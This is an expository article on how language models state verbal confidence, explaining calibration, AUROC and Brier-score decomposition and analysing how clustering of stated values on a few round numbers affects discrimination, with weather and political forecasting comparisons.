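# Clustered verbal confidence in language models and its effect on discrimination

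## What a confidence statement is and how it is scored

Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase in a language model's output that expresses how likely its answer is to be correct. Developers ask models for it because wrong answers often read as fluently as right ones, and a confidence statement could help people decide which answers to check.

Suppose a prompt asks a model to answer a hundred questions and give a percentage confidence with each answer. The model outputs "95%" on 80 of the questions and gets 68 of them right. It outputs "60%" on the other 20 and gets 12 right. The 95s are somewhat too high, since only 85 percent of those answers are correct. A reader also cannot use the number to tell the 68 right answers from the 12 wrong ones, which make up most of the model's 20 mistakes. Lowering every 95 to 85 would correct the overconfidence, but those right and wrong answers would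 still share the same number.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models for a best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". Other prompts ask for a percentage, or for a phrase such as "almost certain", which the researcher converts to a number. Tian and colleagues took their conversions from a survey of 123 people on social media. Asking works with any model that outputs text. It adds only a few tokens to the reply (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024, *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*) and needs no second call unless the prompt asks for the answer first and the confidence afterwards.

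Token probability requires access to more than a model's text. A language model generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. The logarithm of that probability is a logprob, and confidence built on it is logit-based. An answer usually has several tokens, so their probabilities have to be combined. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Getting these probabilities requires no extra call to the model. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, argued that they represent uncertainty about how to word a claim, not about whether it is true. A claim with many possible phrasings may get a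 low probability in each of them. The probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang found that changing this text, with the answer held fixed, could reverse whether stated confidence or token probability looked better.

Access to logprobs has also become less consistent. *DECK* (2026), a study of hallucinations, obtained them from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a locally run Llama model, but not from Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Anthropic's API does not provide them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none and was told that the 3.X models no longer do. Microsoft's documentation lists logprobs as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quote an error message to the same effect,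 though some still got logprobs from certain GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off. For many closed models, a stated number is therefore the only score available from a single call.

Sampling agreement needs nothing but text, and pays for that in calls. The researcher puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how many of the replies match the answer under examination. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, write it as

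$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\},$$

where $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer, the $\hat{Y}_i$ are the $M$ sampled replies, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Four matches out of five give 0.8. The cost grows in proportion to the number of replies, as Xiong and colleagues note, so five samples take about five times the computing of one. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) uses ten calls for each of its combined scores. Sampling has a coarseness of its own, since five samples allow only six possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and a finer scale means more calls.

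### The measures

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $c$ that it outputs, the answers carrying that value are correct with probability $c$: of the answers given 80 percent, 80 percent are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the departures from this into one number. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the share of answers in the bin:

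$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. For the hundred answers above, those given at 95% confidence contribute $0.8 \times |0.85 - 0.95|$ and those at 60% contribute nothing, so the ECE is 0.08. The best possible value is zero. By convention there are usually ten bins, though Yang and colleagues use twenty.

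Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers; Xiong and colleagues call the task failure prediction. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one. The hundred answers form 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. In 544 of them the correct answer has a confidence of 95 and the incorrect one 60, and in 144 the values are reversed. The remaining 912 pairs, more than half of the total, are ties. The AUROC is therefore (544 + 456) / 1,600, or 0.625.

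The Brier score is the squared difference between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), averaged over all answers, so lower is better. In an example from Lin, Hilton and Evans, a correct answer with "Medium" confidence, which they read as 0.5, scores $(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$. The hundred answers have a Brier score of 0.158. Both calibration and discrimination affect this score. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its standard decomposition into reliability (the calibration error), resolution (the sorting power) and the inherent unpredictability of the task.

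In practice, people use these scores for selective prediction, which means accepting the answers whose confidence is above a threshold and rejecting the rest or passing them to someone else. In the example, a threshold of 90 percent keeps 80 of the 100 answers, and 85 percent of those are correct, compared with 80 percent of the full hundred. This leaves 20 answers for a person to check, 12 of which are correct. No threshold would keep 90 answers, or 50, because any threshold between 60 and 95 percent accepts the same 80. Researchers often summarize performance over all thresholds by the area under a curve that plots accuracy, or error, against the share of answers kept.

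Two further measures describe only the stated confidence values. The number of levels is how many distinct values a model uses on a set of questions, here two. Concentration is the share of answers that fall on the most common values, here 80 percent on the single value 95. Neither measure requires an answer key, so both are easy to compute, but they can't show whether a model is more confident in its correct answers. A model that attached a random percentage to each answer would use many levels with little concentration, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. Yang and colleagues therefore report the number of distinct values separately from calibration, as a sign of how informative the scores might be.

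### Why good calibration can go with poor discrimination

Calibration compares the confidence value shared by a group of answers with the fraction of those answers that are right. The two can match exactly without showing which answers are wrong. Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that keeps the order, such as halving every score, leaves AUROC the same but may make calibration much worse. The table scores the same 100 answers, 80 of them right, under four sets of confidence labels, using ten equal bins for ECE.

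| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 80 answers, 60% on 20 (the original) | 0.08 | 0.625 | 0.158 |
| The same, with every 95 lowered to 85 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.150 |
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| 99% on every right answer, 98% on every wrong one | 0.188 | 1 | 0.192 |

The labels in the last row are useless as probabilities, but a threshold between 98 and 99 separates every mistake from every correct answer. The constant 80 in the row above is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish mistakes from correct answers at all. Yang and colleagues make the same point about a constant score equal to the model's true accuracy, and Tian and colleagues make it about a system that guesses on yes-or-no questions and always outputs 50 percent. The constant label also gets a better Brier score than the perfectly sorted labels, so the Brier score cannot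 replace AUROC either.

Something close to the constant label has occurred in practice. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It answered 93.6 percent correctly and gave 100 percent confidence for every answer. The ECE was 0.064, which looks excellent but is just the error rate. Because the confidence was the same for every answer, it didn't help identify the 6.4 percent that were wrong.

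### Early work on stated confidence

Before 2022, research on calibration in language models mostly relied on token probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans instead fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a percentage. The percentage was GPT-3's measured accuracy on that type of question, so all questions of one type had the same label. They acknowledged that this label could be wrong for an easy question such as 10 × 10, which would get a low percentage because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model.

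They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic, and the skill carried over unevenly. On questions with several correct answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, much better than the answer's token probability (0.374) or a baseline that gave every question the same number (0.341). On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155, about the same as the constant baseline (0.153) and worse than token probability (0.104). According to a footnote relevant to clustering, the tuned model seemed to output a given percentage only if that exact percentage had appeared in its training data.

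A year later Tian and colleagues showed that chat models could state useful confidence without such training. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2, all tuned with human feedback, on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often cutting ECE by about half. For GPT-4 on trivia, ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024. Most of the closed models did not offer token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sampling ten answers to each question. Their baseline is therefore a form of sampling agreement, though later papers often cite the result as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities.

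The gains were also mainly gains in calibration. Asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses instead of one on the science questions cut ECE from 0.234 to 0.065, while the area under the curve of accuracy against share of answers kept rose only from 0.744 to 0.763. (Tian and colleagues label this area "AUC", which is easy to misread as AUROC.)

Xiong and colleagues, also in 2023, were more pessimistic. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 averaged an ECE of 0.377 and an AUROC of 0.551 across eight datasets. GPT-4 did better, at 0.180 and 0.627, but its AUROC was still not far from chance. Better prompts reduced calibration error but improved discrimination much less. Sampling improved discrimination more, with agreement among five answers raising GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on GSM8K, though only from 0.522 to 0.656 on professional law.

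Yang and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two 2023 papers to their different ways of asking for confidence. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two findings are also compatible, because a score can be better calibrated than another and still be overconfident.

Xiong and colleagues also noticed that the stated values lay mostly between 80 and 100 percent and were typically multiples of five, which they thought might be an imitation of how people talk about confidence. They did not pursue this much further, but work in 2025 and 2026 studied the clustering itself. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, examined six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that in each of them three values accounted for more than three quarters of the answers. They also varied the 0–100 scale, which earlier studies had mostly taken for granted, to see whether the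 choice of scale affects how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones.

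## What coarse confidence can and cannot cost in theory

Calibration and discrimination both affect the Brier score, so a poor score does not show which one is weak. Meteorologists faced this problem long before language models existed, since weather forecasters also choose from a short list of round probabilities, such as a 30 percent chance of rain. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three terms, which can be used to work out how much coarse confidence should worsen the score before looking at any model.

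### Murphy's decomposition

In this literature a forecaster is anyone or anything that attaches probabilities to events. Here the event is that an answer is right. Suppose a forecaster uses $K$ distinct values. It states the value $c_k$ on $n_k$ of its $N$ answers and gets a fraction $a_k$ of those right, while its accuracy over all $N$ answers is $\bar a$. Let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For any answer at level $k$,

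$$(y-c_k)^2 = (y-a_k)^2 + 2(y-a_k)(a_k-c_k) + (a_k-c_k)^2 .$$

When we average over the answers at that level, the middle term vanishes because $a_k$ is the average of $y$. The first term becomes $a_k(1-a_k)$, the variance of an outcome that is 1 with frequency $a_k$ and 0 otherwise. The Brier score at level $k$ is therefore $(c_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$.

The last step is to average over the levels. The average of $a_k(1-a_k)$ is the variance of outcomes within levels, which equals the total variance, $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, minus the variance between levels. This gives

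$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Reliability is a confusing name, because a lower value is better and zero means perfect calibration. It resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of taking their absolute size. Resolution is the variance of accuracy between confidence levels. It is subtracted, so higher resolution improves the score. It depends only on which answers share a stated value and how often the answers in each group are right, not on the values $c_k$ themselves. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so models with different accuracy start from different baselines.

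Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more practical reading of the terms. Replacing every stated value with the accuracy observed at that value lowers the Brier score by exactly the reliability term. The resolution is how much lower this corrected score is than the score of a forecaster that always states $\bar a$.

A forecaster that always states its average accuracy, like the constant 80 percent label earlier, has one confidence level, with $c_1 = a_1 = \bar a$. Its reliability and resolution terms are zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term.

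### Four groups of questions

Suppose a model answers 400 questions in four groups of 100. Its true chance of being right is 0.95 in the first group, 0.85 in the second, 0.65 in the third and 0.35 in the fourth. Average accuracy is 0.70 and uncertainty is 0.21. The table compares five ways of stating confidence on these questions, assuming each group's accuracy exactly equals its true chance.

| Stated values | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
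|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.85, 0.65, 0.35 | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.1575 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 on the two easier groups, 0.50 on the two harder | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.70 on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 on the two easier groups, 0.90 on the two harder | 0.225 | 0.04 | 0.251 | 0.74 |
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.2525 | 0.0525 | 0.260 | 0.80 |

The forecasters in the first three rows are perfectly calibrated, so ECE is zero for all three. Resolution falls from row to row, because each forecaster gives the same confidence to more questions that differ in their chance of being answered correctly. For the four-value forecaster, accuracy at the four levels differs from the average by 0.25, 0.15, −0.05 and −0.35, and the mean of the squares gives a resolution of 0.0525. For the two-value forecaster, the differences are 0.20 and −0.20, which give a resolution of 0.04.

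AUROC falls because of ties. The model gets 280 questions right and 120 wrong, which makes 33,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. With four confidence values, the right answer has the higher confidence in 23,650 pairs and the lower in 3,650, and 6,300 pairs are ties. With two values, 18,000 pairs are in the right order, 2,000 are in the wrong order and 13,600 are ties. Merging four values into two lowered AUROC by only about 0.06 because it turned 1,650 wrongly ordered pairs into ties as well as 5,650 correctly ordered ones. With one value, every pair is a tie.

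Even the four-value forecaster reaches an AUROC of only 0.80. Its values match the chance of success in every group, but it has no information that separates right from wrong answers within a group. In the hardest group, 35 right answers share a value with 65 wrong ones. A modest AUROC therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's round numbers leave out information it has about which answers are right.

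### What recalibration can repair

The forecaster in the fourth row of the table is more like a language model. It still separates the two easier groups from the two harder ones, but it reports 0.95 and 0.90 where 0.90 and 0.50 would be right. ECE rises to 0.225, and would be the same if both values fell into one bin, because both are too high. The reliability term is 0.081, which raises the Brier score to 0.251, worse than reporting 0.70 every time. AUROC stays at 0.74 because the easier groups still get the higher number.

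Recalibration fixes this. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to fit a function from stated score to observed accuracy (a calibration map) on questions with known answers, then pass all later scores through it. Here the map sends 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.90 to 0.50. The ECE returns to zero and the Brier score to 0.17.

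No calibration map can restore the value of 0.1575, because the map's only input is the stated confidence, so two answers stated at 0.95 must get the same output. The output therefore cannot have more distinct levels than the input. A strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged, while a map with flat stretches creates extra ties.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves the general version. If one forecast is a function of another, its resolution is at most that of the original, and the shortfall is the average squared distance between the accuracies before and after merging. In the example, half the answers had true chances 0.05 away from their new shared accuracy, and half were 0.15 away. The squared distances, 0.0025 and 0.0225, average 0.0125, which matches the drop in resolution from 0.0525 to 0.04. His result also covers forecasts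 that someone could imitate by adding randomness to another forecast. Spreading a model's 95s at random between 91 and 99 would therefore produce more distinct values but no more true resolution. To split the 95s usefully, a developer needs something besides the stated number, such as the topic of the question or another confidence score.

The last row of the table resembles the earlier labels of 99 and 98 percent. All four values are too high and lie within nine points, but they sort the answers as well as the calibrated four-value forecaster does, and recalibration would recover the whole 0.1575. A narrow range of high values is a much smaller problem than it looks if the small differences within it track how often the answers are correct. Before recalibration, though, this forecaster has the worst Brier score in the table. Bröcker notes that no general rule can rank a finer but miscalibrated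 forecaster against a coarser one, because the loss in reliability may outweigh the gain in resolution.

### Which questions share a value

Neither the number of confidence levels nor the concentration of answers on one level determines how much discrimination a forecaster loses. For example, another two calibrated forecasters could answer the same 400 questions, each using two confidence values and assigning one of them to 75 percent of its answers.

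One forecaster separates out the hardest group, assigning it 0.35 and every other group 0.82, the average of those three. Its resolution is 0.041 and its AUROC is 0.71. The other separates out the easiest group, assigning it 0.95 and the rest 0.62, and has a resolution of 0.021 and an AUROC of 0.65. Both use two values and give one of them 75 percent of the time, so a count of stated values would not distinguish them, but the first has about twice the resolution of the second. A model that gives a confidence of 95 on most questions may still be useful if the few exceptions are questions it tends to get wrong.

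The two measures of sorting can also rank forecasters differently. The forecaster that separates only the hardest group has slightly more resolution than the one that splits the groups evenly (0.041 against 0.040) but a lower AUROC (0.71 against 0.74). Resolution squares each group's distance from average accuracy, so separating one very weak group raises it a lot. AUROC compares pairs of answers, and the uneven split leaves more pairs tied.

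### When merging levels raises AUROC

Merging can never raise resolution, but it can raise AUROC. To see why, take two neighbouring levels, the upper with $n_1$ answers and accuracy $a_1$, the lower with $n_2$ answers and accuracy $a_2$. Before the merger, $n_1 a_1 \cdot n_2(1-a_2)$ pairs across the two levels are in the right order and $n_2 a_2 \cdot n_1(1-a_1)$ are in the wrong order. The difference is $n_1 n_2(a_1-a_2)$. Afterwards all these pairs are ties and count one half each. With $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers in total, the changes are

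$$\Delta\,\text{AUROC} = -\frac{n_1 n_2\,(a_1-a_2)}{2RW}, \qquad \Delta\,\text{resolution} = -\frac{n_1 n_2\,(a_1-a_2)^2}{N(n_1+n_2)} .$$

The change in resolution contains a square, so it is zero or negative whatever the accuracies are. The change in AUROC depends on the sign of $a_1-a_2$. If answers at the higher level are right less often than answers at the lower one, merging the two levels raises AUROC.

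Suppose the four-value forecaster swaps its labels for the two harder groups, stating 0.65 where the true chance is 0.35 and 0.35 where it is 0.65. Its resolution is still 0.0525, because resolution does not depend on which label each group gets, but its AUROC drops to 0.71. Labeling both groups 0.50 instead lowers resolution to 0.041 and raises AUROC to 0.75.

A complete reversal like this is probably rare. Fine distinctions are more likely to be mostly noise. A forecaster might be able to tell the easier half of the questions from the harder half, but choose at random between 0.95 and 0.85 for the easier half and between 0.65 and 0.35 for the harder half. It would use four levels, but its AUROC would on average be 0.74, the same as the two-value forecaster's. In any one sample, chance would put some neighbouring levels in the wrong order, so merging neighbouring levels would raise the AUROC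 about as often as it lowered it. A slightly higher AUROC on a coarser scale is therefore not evidence that the coarser scale carries more information.

### Rounding and collapse

A forecaster can also be coarse simply because it rounds. Suppose it has a calibrated belief $b$ about each answer but states the midpoint $m$ of the cell that $b$ falls in. By the same algebra as above, its expected squared error is $b(1-b) + (b-m)^2$, so the rounding adds $(b-m)^2$. If beliefs are evenly spread over a cell of width $w$, the average addition is

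$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2} x^2\,dx = \frac{w^2}{12}.$$

Rounding confidence to the nearest 5 percentage points adds about 0.0002 to the Brier score, and rounding to the nearest 10 adds about 0.0008. Even if every belief lay at the edge of its rounding interval, rounding to the nearest 10 would add only 0.0025. The loss grows with the square of the interval's width, so dividing the range from 0 to 1 into three equal intervals adds 0.009, and dividing it into two adds 0.021.

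In the four-group example, going from four values to two added 0.0125, fifteen times as much as rounding to tens. The increase came from giving questions with chances of 0.65 and 0.35 the same value, not from rounding, since all the values involved are multiples of five. A finer scale would not help a forecaster that continued to treat those questions alike. It is useful to call this collapse, to distinguish it from rounding. A model that puts nearly all its answers on 90, 95 and 100 may lose a great deal, depending on which questions it groups together, while one that assigned every multiple of five from 5 to 100 to the right questions would lose almost nothing.

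For very accurate models, the line between the two is less clear. Suppose a model's true chances of being right are spread evenly between 0.90 and 1.00. Stating 0.95 for every answer adds only the usual 0.0008 to the Brier score, but it removes all the resolution and lowers AUROC from 0.68 to 0.50. Dividing the range into two 5-point cells would give an AUROC of 0.63. The Brier score is therefore a poor way to detect lost discrimination in such models. When nearly all answers are right, differences of a few points are the only guide to the rare mistakes, and stating confidence in 10-point steps can erase those differences.

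The formula also assumes that the fine differences in belief are real. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, gives the exact effect of replacing forecasts with their bin average, without that assumption. The Brier score rises by twice the covariance between forecast and outcome within bins, minus the variance of the forecasts within bins. For calibrated forecasts the covariance equals the variance, so the score worsens by that variance, which is $w^2/12$ when forecasts are evenly spread. If the differences are pure noise, the covariance is zero and rounding improves the score. Rounding away a 10-point difference in stated confidence improves the Brier score if the difference goes with less than a 5-point difference in accuracy, though it might still hurt AUROC.

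Results from image classifiers are consistent with this. Oberman, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models*, sorted a classifier's scores into equally large groups and gave every image the accuracy of its group. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, the Brier score was 0.0343 with both 10 and 100 groups. On the larger ImageNet collection, it was 0.115 with 20 groups and 0.116 with 100. Ten or twenty levels seem to be enough if the answers are evenly divided among them, which they are not when a model gives most of its answers the same confidence.

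### Many levels and few answers

Researchers have to estimate a forecaster's true resolution from a finite set of questions. With many confidence levels and few answers at each, the estimate is usually too high. If only four answers have a stated confidence of 87, their measured accuracy must be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. This scatter looks like variation in accuracy between levels even when true accuracy is the same at every level.

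The size of the bias is easy to find. The square of a measured accuracy exceeds the square of the true one by $a_k(1-a_k)/n_k$ on average. Weighting by $n_k/N$, adding up the levels and allowing for the same effect in the overall average gives an expected excess of

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(1-a_k) - \bar a(1-\bar a)\right],$$

as long as every level has some answers. For the four-value forecaster and 400 questions, this is about 0.001. Now let a forecaster with no knowledge at all scatter the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 at random over the same questions. Its accuracy is 0.70 at every level, and its true resolution is zero. The formula gives 100/400 × 0.21 = 0.0525, the same figure that the four-value forecaster earned by knowing the true chance in every group. In the extreme case where no two answers share a value, every level is either all right or all wrong and measured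 resolution reaches its maximum. AUROC does not have this bias, since random numbers give 0.5 on average however many of them there are.

The bracket in the formula can be negative when there are only a few levels with accuracies close to 0 or 1. This agrees with Ferro and Fricker (2012), who found that the standard decomposition may overestimate or underestimate resolution. They also found that it always overestimates the reliability term, which makes calibration look worse than it is, and proved that no unbiased version exists. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) shows that the usual estimates are therefore too optimistic about the score a forecaster could reach through recalibration.

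Siegert's example shows how much estimated resolution can depend on the method. He used 27 yearly forecasts of whether Europe's summer would be warmer than the one before. Sorting them into five bins and replacing each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin lowered the Brier score from 0.139 to 0.116. Fitting a smooth logistic curve instead lowered it only to 0.128. The estimated resolution was 0.125 with the bins and 0.113 with the curve. Anyone comparing a model's handful of stated values with a score that takes hundreds of values, such as token probability, has to account for this effect before giving much weight to a difference in resolution.

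### Rounding in weather and political forecasts

Weather records allow a direct test of how much resolution is lost when bins are merged. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, grouped in ten bins of 10 percentage points, and redraw it with five bins and with two. They judge that two bins lose too much information. Calculated from the counts in the table, the measured resolution is 0.055 with ten bins, 0.053 with five and 0.041 with two. Halving the number of bins reduced the resolution by about 4 percent, and going down to two reduced it by about a quarter. Two of the original bins hold a single forecast each, so some of the 0.055 is sampling noise and the true losses may be smaller.

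*How much does simplification of probability forecasts reduce forecast quality?* (Doblas-Reyes, Coelho and Stephenson, 2008) reports a larger test on seasonal forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre's computer model produced eleven simulations of each summer from 1981 to 2005. The forecast probability was the share of simulations with unusually high temperatures in the tropics, so it could take twelve values. The researchers grouped these values into two to eleven categories and replaced each forecast with its category's average. This grouping reduced resolution by up to 36 percent. Resolution rose quickly as the number of categories increased from two to six and changed little after that.

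The Brier skill score, which is the proportional improvement over always stating the long-run frequency, fell by up to 57 percent. That larger figure follows from the score's decomposition into resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. The forecasts were overconfident to begin with, so subtracting the reliability term lowered their score, and a given loss of resolution was a larger fraction of what remained.

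The closest human parallel to a model stating percentages comes from political forecasting. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by a research agency of the US intelligence community. The volunteers gave numerical probabilities on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Like models, they favored round numbers, with 49 percent of forecasts at multiples of 10 and another 25 percent at other multiples of 5.

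Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the midpoint of one of seven, three or two equal bins and measured how much this worsened the Brier score. The bins represent phrases that intelligence analysts use. Seven bins correspond to a list running from "remote" to "almost certain", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to wording such as "we judge". The table shows the average proportional increase in Brier score across questions, with the median in brackets.

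| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

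A calibrated forecaster whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a Brier score of one sixth. The rounding formula, $w^2/12$, predicts that this score will increase by 1.0 percent with seven bins, 5.6 percent with three and 12.5 percent with two. The increases for the untrained individuals are surprisingly close to these predictions. This is partly luck, because the real forecasts were far from evenly spread (19 percent were exactly 0 or 1) and the table averages ratios over questions.

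Superforecasters, the top 2 percent of each year's participants, lost far more accuracy from rounding. Much of this loss follows from how the Brier score is calculated. Someone who correctly states 98 percent has an expected Brier score of about 0.02. Moving the forecast to 83.3 percent, the midpoint of the top third, adds another 0.02, which doubles the score, though the absolute change is small. The shift is also a calibration error, which a reader could correct by learning what this person's "high confidence" usually means. Friedman and colleagues checked for this by rounding to the average of the actual forecasts in each range instead of the midpoint, and report that their findings held.

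Precision did not help everywhere on the scale. Among all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts (below 14 percent or above 86) into seven bins improved the median Brier score by 0.5 percent. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the improvement was 7.5 percent. These improvements would be expected from the result of Stephenson and colleagues if people's distinctions between, say, 95 and 100 percent overstate the real differences in frequency. For superforecasters, rounding the extremes worsened the score by 32 percent at the median.

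Everyone in the study answered in numbers, and the rounding came afterwards, so the results concern information already present in the forecasts. They cannot show whether people given only three options would have sorted the events equally well. Friedman and colleagues also do not report AUROC.

They estimated how many bins each person's forecasts could support by finding the smallest number at which rounding did no detectable harm. For the average superforecaster, that number was 11.3. Their regression gives about 3.6 for an otherwise typical participant, although people who answered more questions tend to get higher figures, partly because small losses are easier to detect in more data. They had expected participants who often used values other than multiples of ten to lose more from rounding, but found no such relationship after controlling for skill, effort, training and teamwork.

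## How concentrated the stated values are

Language models that state their confidence as a percentage often use more distinct values than the average superforecaster's answers could support, which is about eleven. But most of the models' answers fall on only two or three of the values they use.

### Six models on a 0–100 scale

Dai and Wang made the most complete count, putting 3,136 questions to each of six models: 1,000 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. They asked for the answer first and then for an integer from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). In a pilot that did not require an integer, about 8 percent of replies gave a fraction or a range such as 85–90. The models ran at temperature zero, so they always output the most probable next token.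 The table shows results averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Most common value (share of answers) | Top three values | Number of levels | Overall accuracy | Accuracy at most common value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 81% | 85% | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 76% | 79% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 79% | 83% | 0.82 |
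| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 72% | 76% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 78% | 79% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 68% | 71% | 0.74 |

The scale has 101 values, and no model used more than 28 of them. Depending on the model, 89 to 97 percent of the stated confidence values were multiples of five, and the middle 90 percent spanned only 7 to 12 points. On MMLU, 88 percent of GPT-5.2's values were still multiples of five when it ran at temperature 1, which allows less probable tokens to be sampled.

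Dai and Wang also report entropy, a measure of spread that reflects how evenly a model uses its values. Entropy would be 6.66 bits if a model used all 101 values equally often, and 1 bit if it used only two equally often. The six models range from 0.95 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1.88 for Llama 4 Maverick, about the same as using two to four values equally often.

When a model stated its most common confidence value, it was right less often than that value implies. This was true of every model, and the gap was 10 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Qwen3-30B. Dai and Wang conclude that the most common value works as a default output. The gap alone shows only overconfidence, but their conclusion has better support from the finding that answers at the most common value were only one to four percentage points more likely to be right than the model's average answer.

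The AUROCs look high for answers this concentrated, and two of them are inconsistent with the other reported figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68 percent of its answers. It got 79 percent of those right and 78 percent of all answers right, so about 76 percent of the answers below 100 must have been right. Each of these correct answers ranks below every wrong answer stated at 100. The AUROC could therefore average at most about 0.62, given the shares and accuracies that Dai and Wang report for each dataset, even if every correct answer below 100 ranked above every wrong one below 100. They report 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, the limit is about 0.69 and the reported figure is 0.74. The reported entropies are also too low for the shares of the top values. Gemini's should be at least 1.37 bits.

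An error in either the counts or the AUROCs would explain the conflict. The other four AUROCs pass this check because correct answers can rank above a most common value of 90 or 95. If the 0.88 for GPT-5.2 is correct, a model can give 42 percent of its answers the same confidence value and still separate right answers from wrong ones well, as long as most of the wrong answers get lower values.

Xiong and colleagues saw similar clustering in older models. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that Aya23 and Llama3-70B stated confidence only in multiples of 0.1, which allows at most 11 levels.

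### Small models at the ceiling

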